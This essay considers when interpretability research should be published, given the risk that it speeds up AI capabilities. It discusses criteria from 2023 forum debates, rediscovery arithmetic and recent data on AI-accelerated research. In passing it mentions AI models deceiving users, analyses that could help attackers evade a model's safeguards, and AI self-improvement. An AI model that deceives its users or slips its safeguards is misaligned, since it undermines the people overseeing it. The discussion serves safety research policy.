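# Deciding whether to publish an interpretability result: the criteria proposed in 2023 and how they hold up

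## The publication decision and the dispute of 2023

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Many people do it to make AI systems safer, since a developer who can see how a model arrives at its answers has a better chance of noticing that it is deceiving its users. But knowing how a model works may also help engineers build a more powerful one. A researcher with a new finding therefore has to decide whether to publish it, and to what audience. In 2022 and 2023, people working on AI safety argued about how to make that decision and proposed questions an author might ask before deciding.

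### What an interpretability result is

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design a neural network's training process, but the network learns its abilities by mechanisms that the developers almost never understand. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters. When the network processes an input, it combines the input with the parameters by simple arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read all of these numbers, but Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that nobody knows what they mean.

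The standard design for language models is the transformer. It cuts a text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. Several units, the attention heads, do this in parallel. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings across a mixture of information in those proportions. A further component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both components add their output to what was already there. After L layers, leaving aside some rescaling, the activations are therefore a sum:

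h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the input text in numerical form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components.

An interpretability result is typically a claim about some of these parts. Suppose one number in the activations is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing that number also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, Barez and colleagues would accept that it stands for the concept. Other results describe what an attention head does or how several components together carry out a task, and some results are methods. Most of the dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, the search for the algorithm that the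 network runs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "insights" for all these kinds of result: findings about how models represent or process inputs, explanations of mechanisms, and methods that clarify behaviour.

Orgad and colleagues observe that designers still improve models largely by trial and error, which is slow and may not carry over to a new setting. An engineer who knows which design choice causes which behaviour can rule out many modifications without testing them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones. Potts also credits close study of transformers with better ways of encoding word order, which helped to make today's very long inputs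 possible. This second example counts only if interpretability includes informal, ad hoc analysis, as Potts assumes. The sceptics Potts answers say that interpretability has played no prominent part in the field's recent progress.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's argument

In April 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan posted an essay about which mechanistic interpretability research should be published. It appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much discussion of AI safety. They worried that research meant to improve safety could unintentionally help make AI more powerful, an effect called a capability externality.

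Hobbhahn and Chan began with the benefits of publishing. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is probably hard, and many people will have to combine their work to solve it. Newcomers and people without connections cannot build on documents that circulate in small private groups. Publications bring researchers jobs and grants, and they draw academics into the field. Authors who expect readers also check their findings more carefully, and readers send corrections. They concluded that publishing is good as long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment, and conceded that this is often hard to predict.

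They described three routes from a result to greater capabilities:

- **Direct insight.** An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it perform better. They knew of no case in which this had happened, though some work had made a network more interpretable at almost no cost in performance.
- **Motivation for new work.** A finding may give a capabilities team (researchers or engineers whose aim is to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to run) an idea for a different design. Two papers had by then cited an interpretability finding as a core motivation. One of them proposed an architecture called H3 and helped to start the whole discussion, according to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post of September 2023.
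- **Faster iteration.** A tool that reliably showed whether a model had learned a given concept would let engineers adjust its training and check the effect much sooner.

Up to 2023, most capability advances had come from broad ideas combined with trial and error, not from interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan were not much reassured by this, because they thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. On that view, interpretability had done little harm because it was still too weak to be of much use for either, and the risk would grow as the methods improved.

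Hobbhahn and Chan also argued that a clean record is weak evidence of safety because the impact of findings is heavy-tailed, with a small number of them accounting for most of the total effect. The paper that introduced the transformer changed the whole field, while most papers change very little. Suppose, for illustration, that one result in a hundred does serious damage. An author who publishes five results will then see no damage about 95 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself five times). Five harmless publications are therefore almost as likely as they would be if no result were ever dangerous, so they are little evidence that publishing is safe. They are even weaker evidence about a sixth result if the first five were minor and the sixth is a major finding. Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that benefits are heavy-tailed too, which makes the argument difficult to apply, because the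 rare result that could do most harm might also be the one that alignment most needs. Heavy tails also limit what anyone can infer from a handful of past cases, including reassuring ones.

Publishing is a matter of degree, and the essay distinguishes four levels, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. a private document or preprint, sent to a few people whom the author trusts to keep it confidential;
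2. a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, probably the public venue with the highest share of readers who care about alignment;
3. a paper on a public preprint server, the least that academics usually recognise as research;
4. a paper at a major conference, with the widest and most mixed readership.

The order is not strict, because a forum post can go viral. A Twitter thread, for example, had brought one of Nanda's posts to a large academic audience. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, which means choosing the audience for each result according to its risk. They would share foundational insights into how networks work with trusted readers first. They thought methods for detecting something inside a model were less risky, and that one more example of a known kind of mechanism carried very little risk.

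Their default was caution, because nobody can take a publication back. Archives keep copies of deleted pages, and a reader who remembers a method can rebuild it. They added that most people in machine learning do not work on alignment, so a wider audience mainly adds people with other priorities, while most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community. They advised authors who were unsure to ask someone more senior. They told beginners without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to produce an information hazard (true information whose spread can cause harm).

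Hobbhahn and Chan also set out a case for accepting some risk. If catastrophe is most likely to come from models that deceive people, and only interpretability can expose the deception, then spreading interpretability methods may be worth some added capability. Progress that comes from understanding might also be safer than progress from scale alone. They doubted that this safety advantage would last, because they expected engineers to soon modify the better-understood designs by trial and error and make them opaque again.

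### The range of opinion

Hobbhahn and Chan found their colleagues' views too varied to combine, so they printed five statements with the essay. One contributor, identified only as Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Richard ranked the danger far below other worries and said that objections to publishing seemed to come more from a moral rule against contributing to harm than from any estimate of consequences.

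Nanda also favoured openness, but thought publication norms mattered less than which research people choose to do and what the field admires. He thought that if a result would be harmful to publish, its author should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that valued scientific understanding over raising a model's scores, and expected secrecy to stunt its growth. He thought trying to trace every indirect effect on capabilities was paralysing. His one test for an individual result was whether it would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

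Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, asked why interpretability should face this scrutiny. Basic research of any kind can help capabilities teams, and many techniques that make a network more interpretable also make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was already changing the world, and its effects had been examined only hastily and after the fact. Casper agreed with Nanda that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, but wanted anyone who did it anyway to have no financial stake in the outcome.

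Lucius, another contributor who appears by first name only, thought researchers would not have such a choice of safer research for long. In his view, alignment requires enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by hand and without any training. Engineers had found current architectures largely by guesswork, so anyone with that much understanding could probably improve on them enormously, which would make the understanding dangerous. Lucius wanted the field to set up confidentiality agreements, based at first only on honour, before it needed them.

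Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar argument in a post shortly before. He supported interpretability research, guessed that it was not yet close to dangerous insights, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter, researchers would first come across serious capability improvements, and he thought they should then stop publishing them. They could still share results freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more urgent to close off research that aims directly at capabilities.

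Soares and Nanda therefore agreed more about the work of 2023 than their general positions suggest. They differed mainly over what to do after a success. Commenters disagreed about a more immediate question, which was what it means for publishing that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. One argued that publishing does most for the smaller group's relative progress. Another, commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, argued that capabilities researchers will be the ones to exploit any finding useful to both fields, because their work is easier and there are more of them. The answer depends on what a given finding is useful for and whether capabilities researchers lacked it, as well as on the size of each group.

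The harm done by secrecy also depends on the kind of result. A reply to Soares pointed out that interpretability is partly software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix it. A small closed group could hardly develop a good tool without those users, though it might lose little by keeping a single theoretical insight to itself.

Opinion in the field has since moved towards openness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, still named faster capabilities among the possible harms of the research and listed Hobbhahn and Chan among those recommending selective publication. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues sorted the risks into four classes, none of which is the acceleration of capabilities: false confidence, tools that fail in use, attacks on models, and resources drawn away from other safety work. They advise authors to withhold some detailed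 analyses of safety-critical behaviour, which could help attackers get round a model's safeguards, but they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. Some researchers now seek the improvements in models that Hobbhahn and Chan had feared as a side effect. Potts wants the field to produce more concrete improvements, and Orgad and colleagues count better performance among the outcomes that make a finding worthwhile.

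The research has changed too. Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Neither team now prioritises the near-complete understanding that Lucius had in mind. His prediction about how such understanding would affect capabilities remains untested.

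### The four questions

An author with a particular result in hand needs something narrower than a general attitude to openness. Four questions from the discussions of 2022 and 2023 serve that purpose:

1. Do capabilities teams need this insight, or does something else limit their progress?
2. Would another group soon reach the same result without having seen this one?
3. Does the result concern a toy model, a small network trained on a simple artificial task, or a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence?
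4. Does the result help safety researchers more than it helps engineers who want to make models stronger?

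## Do capabilities teams need the insight, and would others soon find it?

Whether capabilities teams need a result depends on their bottleneck, the input whose shortage currently limits their progress. Teams that already have more ideas than they can test would gain little from another one in an interpretability paper, but teams that are stuck because they don't understand their models might gain a lot.

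### What capabilities teams are short of

The usual answer in 2023 was that a lack of understanding was not holding capabilities teams back, because progress had come from larger models and trial and error. A commenter had made this case in a 2019 forum discussion of interpretability researcher Chris Olah's views. The commenter wrote that designing networks from principles faced strong competition from ordinary machine learning and from neural architecture search, where a program tries out network designs automatically, and would have to improve enormously to compete. The commenter therefore expected interpretability to be useful well before it accelerated capabilities, and would have been more cautious if it had seemed to be accelerating them already. The best example of a capabilities benefit up to then was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, which had done more to make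 networks behave as intended than to raise their scores. Another participant added that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so capabilities teams could probably also produce it without much understanding.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter argued for publication on the grounds that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety. If the safety researchers were equally able and all moved to capabilities work, they would speed it up by less than 10 per cent. Not publishing, however, could halve the pace of safety research. A critic replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had turned text predictors into a useful product. The commenter doubted the example but agreed that the argument fails if safety research supplies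 something that capabilities teams cannot easily get by looking for it directly.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. *What just happened?*, a forum essay, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading companies push towards more powerful systems. The commenter who did the arithmetic thought it plausible that safety-minded people had sped AI up, but mainly by doing capabilities research themselves. If that is correct, the history provides little evidence about how dangerous it is to publish safety findings.

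The main reply to the argument from trial and error is that guesswork is a good substitute for understanding only while each guess takes little computing power to test. When a test takes a large share of a company's computing power, a finding that rules out a bad design in advance saves much more. A participant in the 2019 discussion expected experimenters to use such findings to narrow their search and then go back to trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan later also predicted a return to trial and error.

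Understanding may also matter more for some kinds of progress than for others. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, another forum post, distinguishes small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of a new approach. Researchers make small improvements by quickly changing and testing designs, and the post argues that most interpretability tools are too slow to help with this. Tools that display the progress of a training run are an exception. The post's conclusion about new approaches is more tentative. It describes a scenario in which capabilities researchers ignore interpretability as an academic curiosity until one result improves performance, and then all start working on it.

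In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that important insights are still missing on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He thinks the world already has more than enough computing power for whoever finds them, so more of it would not bring AGI much closer. On this view, an insight could be dangerous even if today's companies have no use for it. Byrnes also allows that there may be no important insights left to find.

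More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which describes research as a chain of steps. People design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and merge successful ideas into the main model. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. As AI agents take over some of the work, the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. OpenAI adds that computing power, or compute, may become a more important limit as other shortages ease.

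An episode in August 2026 gives more direct evidence about compute. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the freed compute went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so OpenAI does not seem to have been short of things to try. The quick switch does not prove that those experiments were good ones, because a company has reason to keep expensive chips busy in any case.

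Skilled labour has also been scarce. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports an 11-week study by the evaluation organisation METR of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If the central figure is roughly right, a shortage of labour must have been slowing Anthropic's research, because AI assistance made a large difference.

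The agents mostly do engineering. In OpenAI's September figures, they write more code, give more technical help and monitor more training runs, while high-level planning remains a minimal part of their output. Much of the recent acceleration may therefore be faster trial and error, as the 2019 commenter would have expected. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so an outside author cannot see the most relevant evidence.

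Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of how labour and compute combine. Researchers discover better algorithms at a rate that depends on their labour, L, and on the compute available for experiments, K. If both matter about equally, then:

rate of discovery = constant × √(L × K)

A company therefore needs nine times as much labour to discover improvements three times as fast with the same K. Cotra estimates that discoveries had to come two to three times as fast to double Anthropic's overall pace of progress, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not speed up. Squaring those numbers gives four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up, but calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally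 estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Neither input in this formula is a strict bottleneck, because more of either always raises the rate. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the rate would depend on K alone and extra labour would add nothing. Under this formula, "ideas are not the bottleneck" would mean only that ideas help less than one might expect.

The formula also helps distinguish between results. A proposal for a new architecture adds little where compute is short, because it is one more candidate that needs compute for testing. If an interpretability tool lets a team skip half of its planned experiments without missing any improvement, the effect is the same as doubling K. The rate rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent, and it would double if compute were a strict bottleneck. An author should therefore worry less about adding to the supply of ideas than about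 showing engineers which experiments they can skip. Hobbhahn and Chan's route of faster iteration concerns results that save experiments.

### Wentworth's "nobody cares" model

Even a result that capabilities teams need helps them only if they notice it and use it. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this rarely happens, a view he called the "nobody cares" model. On this model, the median paper receives almost no citations except from its own author, most people who cite a paper have not read all of it, and the median number of people who try to use it is zero. An author who wants a result to go unnoticed can therefore usually publish it, as long as they don't promote it.

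Wentworth attributes this to a gap between theory and practice. Most ideas that sound good to intelligent people do little when someone builds them. Those that do work take months of effort and often need further insights and components that do not exist yet. Machine learning has especially many clever ideas that fail, so practitioners are right to ignore theory until they see evidence that it works.

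A flashy demonstration supplies that evidence because it shows that somebody has already crossed the gap. An author who is well known or has produced impressive work before can also attract readers earlier. Wentworth concluded that theorists need not worry much about privacy if they avoid flashy demonstrations, have little name recognition outside alignment, and are not working on anything that would immediately and directly advance capabilities. He would not publish a result that would advance them in this way, because even a few readers might test it and produce the demonstration themselves.

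He pointed out that authors who rely on obscurity have to stay obscure, since a later success would send readers back to their earlier work. They may then have to keep the later success secret.

Wentworth had theoretical alignment research in mind, and interpretability fits his conditions less well. An interpretability result is often an experiment on a working model, so the gap between theory and practice is already narrower. Much of the work also comes from well-known companies, and capabilities researchers sometimes pay attention to it. The H3 paper, for example, used an interpretability finding as motivation.

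Byrnes objected that the model describes the wrong readers. He was worried about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, not the many practitioners who follow whatever is popular or immediately useful. He compared AI to a contest to build the fastest vehicle, in which the public follows a race between trains while somebody else tries to build the first rocket. The rocket builder needs heat-resistant tiles, so they ignore the news about trains and search the obscure literature on tiles. A reader like this can recognise a useful result without a demonstration.

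Wentworth largely accepted this. Few people did technical work on abstraction, his own subject, so a pioneer looking for such work could plausibly find his. He expected that person to recognise the theory they needed after a few days' study. He had hoped that anyone who found his work would also absorb the alignment arguments around it. Byrnes replied that he often took insights from scientists while ignoring what they said about alignment, and that others could do the same with his own writing.

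Byrnes's ideal policy was to work out the entire path to AGI, tell nobody, and then publish nothing that lies on that path. He admitted that the first step is hard. Most authors cannot do it, so they have no way to tell whether a result lies on the path.

A second objection was that the model is self-defeating, since it is hard to see how alignment research can help if nobody cares about it. The field also needs to recruit talented people, many of whom want recognition. Wentworth answered that some work can be useful without spreading widely, because people who need a theory will look for it. He made an exception for incremental interpretability research, which needs many participants and tools that reach a large audience. His defence is therefore weakest for the work that interpretability researchers most often want to share.

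Other commenters worried about how published findings accumulate. An author might publish 95 per cent of their findings because each looks harmless by itself, then combine them with a new insight and keep the result secret because it would clearly advance capabilities. By then most of the necessary findings would be public, and anyone who looked at them in the right way could supply the missing insight. One commenter also expected the alignment field to grow so much that somebody else might turn an obscure early insight into a flashy demonstration.

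Wentworth guessed that publishing 95 per cent of the insights behind an invention would shorten the average wait until an outsider built it by about 10 per cent, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20 per cent. He compared this to a software library that nobody uses. Even if the library is almost complete, a programmer who needs the same function will probably write it from scratch. These figures are intuitions, and even a 20 per cent reduction can matter, since it would take a year off a five-year wait. Wentworth also granted that the objection was partly right because, like Hobbhahn and Chan, he expected insights that are useful for alignment to tend to be useful for capabilities too.

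### What AI agents change

The "nobody cares" model depends on human attention being limited, since reading obscure papers takes time and trying out their ideas takes months. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter pointed out that a future AI system trained on such texts would have time to read everything, but thought this mostly good because it might make AI better at alignment research. Another imagined an adversary using AI to search through old blog posts.

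Agents have since made it much easier to try things. OpenAI published new measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement. In October, agents worked for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

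A company with this much labour can test ideas that its staff would once have dismissed. This weakens Wentworth's argument most for results that an agent can test on a small model with a clear score, and less for ideas that show their value only at full scale, because compute still limits how many of those a company can try. Agents also remain uneven at engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

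Choosing what to try is a separate skill, and agents seem weaker at it. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that can contribute such insights may also be able to recognise one in an obscure paper. None of these figures measures how often agents use outside research, so the size of the effect is unknown.

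Agents also have an opposite effect, because they produce candidate improvements that people have to check. The Rundown AI expects that companies may need to spend more time on replication and review. A published interpretability result then competes with a longer queue of internal ideas. And if agents inside a company can generate the same insight, publication helps that company less, because it might soon have found the insight anyway.

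### Waiting for someone else to publish

Publishing a result changes little if another group is about to discover it independently, meaning without having seen the first group's work. The effect that matters is the counterfactual one, which is the difference between what happens if the result is published and what would have happened otherwise.

Byrnes turned this into a rule when replying to four conditions that the researcher Beren Millidge had proposed for calling an idea hazardous. He suggested that if capabilities researchers would work out an idea and publish it anyway before AI transforms the world, its author might hold it back and do something else until they do, even if the idea has some value for safety. If the idea is wrong, holding it back also avoids spreading a mistake.

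In the discussion under *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, Byrnes imagines a researcher who secretly knows X, a key ingredient of AGI. Sharing X would let a colleague work out an alignment idea, Y. Byrnes would keep X secret, because someone will publish it sooner or later and the colleague can work on Y then. Until that happens, the colleague has plenty of other useful alignment research to do. Publishing X early might bring AGI closer, which would leave every safety researcher with less time.

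Someone could draw the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. If capabilities researchers will soon have X anyway, publishing it now gives them only a short head start, so the harm is small and safety researchers may as well benefit. Both arguments are incomplete, because early rediscovery reduces the harm from waiting as well as the harm from publishing.

An invented example makes the comparison easier. Suppose that a group which uses a result works faster until the moment when it would have had the result anyway. Its expected gain from publication is then:

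gain = chance of use × speed-up × months until rediscovery

Suppose capabilities teams have a 20 per cent chance of using the result, which would make them 5 per cent faster, and others would rediscover it in six months. Capabilities teams would then gain an expected 0.2 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.06 months of progress, or about two days. If safety researchers have a 60 per cent chance of using it and would become 10 per cent faster, they would gain 0.6 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.36 months, or about eleven days. If rediscovery took only one month, the gains would shrink to 0.01 and 0.06 months, but safety researchers would still gain six times as much.

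Whether a ratio of six is enough depends on how the author weighs the two kinds of progress. An author who thinks one month of faster capabilities does more harm than six months of safety research can repair should not publish, whenever they expect others to rediscover the result. The formula also treats each result separately, so it does not account for the danger of results accumulating. A result that is unlikely to be used today may become much more likely to be used once somebody supplies the missing pieces.

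Byrnes points out that safety researchers who lack the result would do other useful work, so the relevant speed-up is the result's advantage over the best other work they could do. If that advantage were 1 per cent instead of 10, their gain over six months would be 0.6 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.036 months, less than the capabilities gain of 0.06. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that alignment mainly lacks conceptual insights, which have to come one after another, while capabilities research already has methods that improve with scale. If so, the advantage could be larger in some cases, because an insight that alignment lacks could help safety researchers far more than it helps engineers.

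The comparison can change if the two groups would rediscover the insight at different times. The table below keeps the original chances of use and speed-ups.

| Months until capabilities teams rediscover it | Months until safety researchers rediscover it | Capabilities gain (months) | Safety gain (months) | Safety gain ÷ capabilities gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 |
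| 1 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 72 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Safety and capabilities groups probably differ in which results they find easily. Capabilities researchers are more numerous and usually get clearer feedback from their experiments, which should help them find many results first. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* adds that organisations are good at different things, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is not just a small OpenAI. A theoretical result that comes easily to a safety group might therefore take a company much longer.

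Secrecy can widen the difference. Byrnes's rule works best if the second discoverer publishes, but leading companies now keep much of what they learn to themselves. Anthropic had most of METR's strongest evidence removed from the public assessment, and METR quotes its reason as protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a company finds a result after a month and keeps it secret, safety researchers elsewhere may wait a year or more, as in the third row of the table. Byrnes considered this possibility and was content with it, because the company's own safety team could use the result and the company could move more slowly while its competitors did not have it. But outside researchers would get nothing from waiting, and the company might not slow down.

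The fourth row can arise when safety researchers already share results in private. Those who receive a confidential draft benefit at once, much as if they had immediately rediscovered the result themselves. Among safety researchers, publishing it afterwards helps only those who did not receive the draft, while capabilities teams get the insight the full two years sooner.

An author estimating these dates should count only discoveries that people will act on. Byrnes thinks that somebody has probably already proposed whatever ideas will lead to AGI, without persuading anyone. A stranger repeating such an idea would have little effect, but a prominent scientist presenting it in a keynote speech, or a group releasing ready-to-use code, might have a large one. Similarly, Wentworth thinks it is fairly safe to discuss an idea that has been public for some time without catching on, unless the speaker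 has a very large following.

When several groups hold the same unpublished result, it becomes public as soon as one of them releases it. That group is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate of the danger or the highest tolerance for risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Wentworth concluded from this that an idea many people already have will probably not stay secret for long.

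## Is the result about a toy or a frontier model, and whom does it help?

Researchers outside the leading companies can only guess what teams working on capabilities need and how soon another group will find the same result. They know far more about their own result, including what kind of network it concerns and what a reader could do with it.

### Distance from the frontier

A toy model differs from a frontier model in size, training data and often design. A finding about a toy model has to carry over to much larger systems before it can help anyone improve them, and many findings don't. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and Mckernon (2023) think that detailed study of one specific model, without wider application, is unlikely to make AI more powerful. Their example is Nanda's analysis of a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers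 wrap round like the hours on a clock. They add that such work improves general techniques and understanding, which can have unforeseen applications. Nanda would be surprised if the study directly helped capabilities, though another forum contributor saw some chance of it in the long run.

The same reasoning can apply to large models. One commenter expected most capability gains from interpretability to come from repairing a particular model. For example, a researcher might discover that a model is biased in one subject because its training data were too uniform. The researcher could then fix it by retraining on more varied data, which would not improve anyone else's model.

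Results about models far from the frontier are also less useful for safety. Another commenter guessed that researchers could quickly develop advanced transparency tools for image classifiers trained on simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, but saw no reason to expect those tools to work on language models. Nicholas Kross, who wrote about the dangers of interpretability in 2023, said that research on toy models could be useless, while research on the newest models could make them more dangerous.

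In the invented example from the previous section, suppose that a similar result about a toy model has only one chance in four of carrying over. The chance of use falls from 20 to 5 per cent for capabilities teams and from 60 to 15 per cent for safety researchers. Over six months, the capabilities gain falls from 0.06 to 0.015 months and the safety gain from 0.36 to 0.09 months. Using a toy model therefore lowers the stakes of the decision, but the safety gain is still six times as large as the capabilities gain. Some benefits of publishing don't depend on the result carrying over, such as giving newcomers a fully worked example to learn from, and these favour publication.

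However, researchers often choose a toy model because they can analyse it completely and hope to find a principle that holds for neural networks in general. Hobbhahn and Chan considered foundational insights the riskiest kind because they can lead to major changes in how engineers design or train models. One of their examples was superposition, the way a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. They thought that a breakthrough in understanding it could greatly improve interpretability, but could also lead to designs that cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. That risk would be the same if the breakthrough came from a tiny network.

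The size of the model and the generality of the finding are therefore separate matters, as these examples show:

| | Narrow finding | General finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Toy model** | The algorithm that one small network uses for modular addition | A principle that explains how networks of any size store concepts |
| **Frontier model** | A gap in one model's training data that causes errors in one subject | A change of design that improves every transformer |

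General findings are riskier in both rows. Shovelain and Mckernon's example of understanding that increased capabilities is a general finding. Researchers at DeepMind worked out how a language model's size should grow with the available computing power, and used the pattern to train Chinchilla, which outperformed its competitors. Other companies could apply the same pattern to their own models. This work was not interpretability in the usual sense, because it did not examine a network's internal workings, but it shows how widely a general relationship can be useful.

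Model size still affects how strong the evidence is. A general claim based on a toy model is a conjecture until somebody tests it at scale, and capabilities teams may not want to use computing power on a test that could fail. They don't have to take that risk if the author has already confirmed the finding in a frontier model. An author who repeats an experiment on larger models to make a paper more convincing therefore also makes the result more useful to engineers.

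### Rules for judging who benefits

Under Nanda's test, direct help to capabilities researchers counts against publishing a result only if the result adds nothing to anyone's understanding of models. Nanda was also willing to accept some direct help to capabilities. He thought it important to practise using interpretability to improve training on human feedback, which he expected would easily increase both capabilities and alignment.

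Kross cared more about human control than about understanding. He considered a project dangerous if it gives people a more detailed picture of an AI's thinking without a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train. He considered a project less dangerous if it is part of a mechanism for steering the AI's behaviour, or if it makes a system that people rely on safer but somewhat less powerful or general. He compared understanding without control to sitting in a self-driving car about to hit a wall and getting a more accurate estimate of the angle of impact. He accepted that controlling an AI requires interpretability, but thought that interpretability alone would not provide that control.

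A commenter pointed out an inconsistency in these rules. Kross had defined dangerous work as work that increases capabilities without improving alignment, yet he classed anything that makes powerful models easier to train as dangerous, regardless of its effect on alignment. Kross replied that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use powerful models, so both descriptions fit. That answer relies on a broad assumption about the field and does not help an author whose result improves both capabilities and alignment.

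Shovelain and Mckernon consider it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because engineers could feed information about the plans back into the system and make it a better planner. They also consider explanations for human readers much safer than explanations that an AI can use, since a system that understands itself could improve itself quickly. GPT-4 had already written explanations of individual neurons in the older GPT-2. The distinction between human and AI readers is now hard to apply to publications, because AI agents do part of the leading companies' research and can read whatever people read.

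The distinction between values and plans also has a weakness. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* treats alignment as a kind of capability, because a brilliant AI is useless if it does not do what its owner wants. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to want better control over a model's aims. The post considers this kind of dual use less threatening, since people mostly want the research for its intended purpose. But it warns that such research can make it more profitable to build larger models that carry out plans in the real world, before anyone knows how to make them safe.

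Hobbhahn and Chan sorted results by type and put the risk of probing between that of foundational insights and that of reporting one more circuit (a group of components that together perform some task). A probe is a simple detector that reads a concept from a model's activations, and they thought probes usually have no major implications for a model's design. Kross's rules would instead class a probe as dangerous unless it is part of a method of control, because a probe gives a clearer picture of what a model represents but no way to change it.

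A hypothetical result shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose a researcher builds a tool to locate the cause of a model's errors. The user supplies two wordings of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. The tool records the model's activations on both, then repeats the failed run many times, each time replacing one component's activations with those from the successful run. If replacing one attention head's output corrects the answer, that head is probably part of the cause. The researcher developed the tool on a small network, but it works on any transformer.

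| Whose rule | What it implies for the tool |
|---|---|
| Nanda | Publish. It helps capabilities researchers directly, but it also adds to the understanding of models. |
| Kross | Dangerous if it only locates errors, and less dangerous if it also lets users correct them. Dangerous in either case if it makes powerful models cheaper to train. |
| Shovelain and Mckernon | Safer for errors that come from a model's values, and riskier for errors in its planning. |
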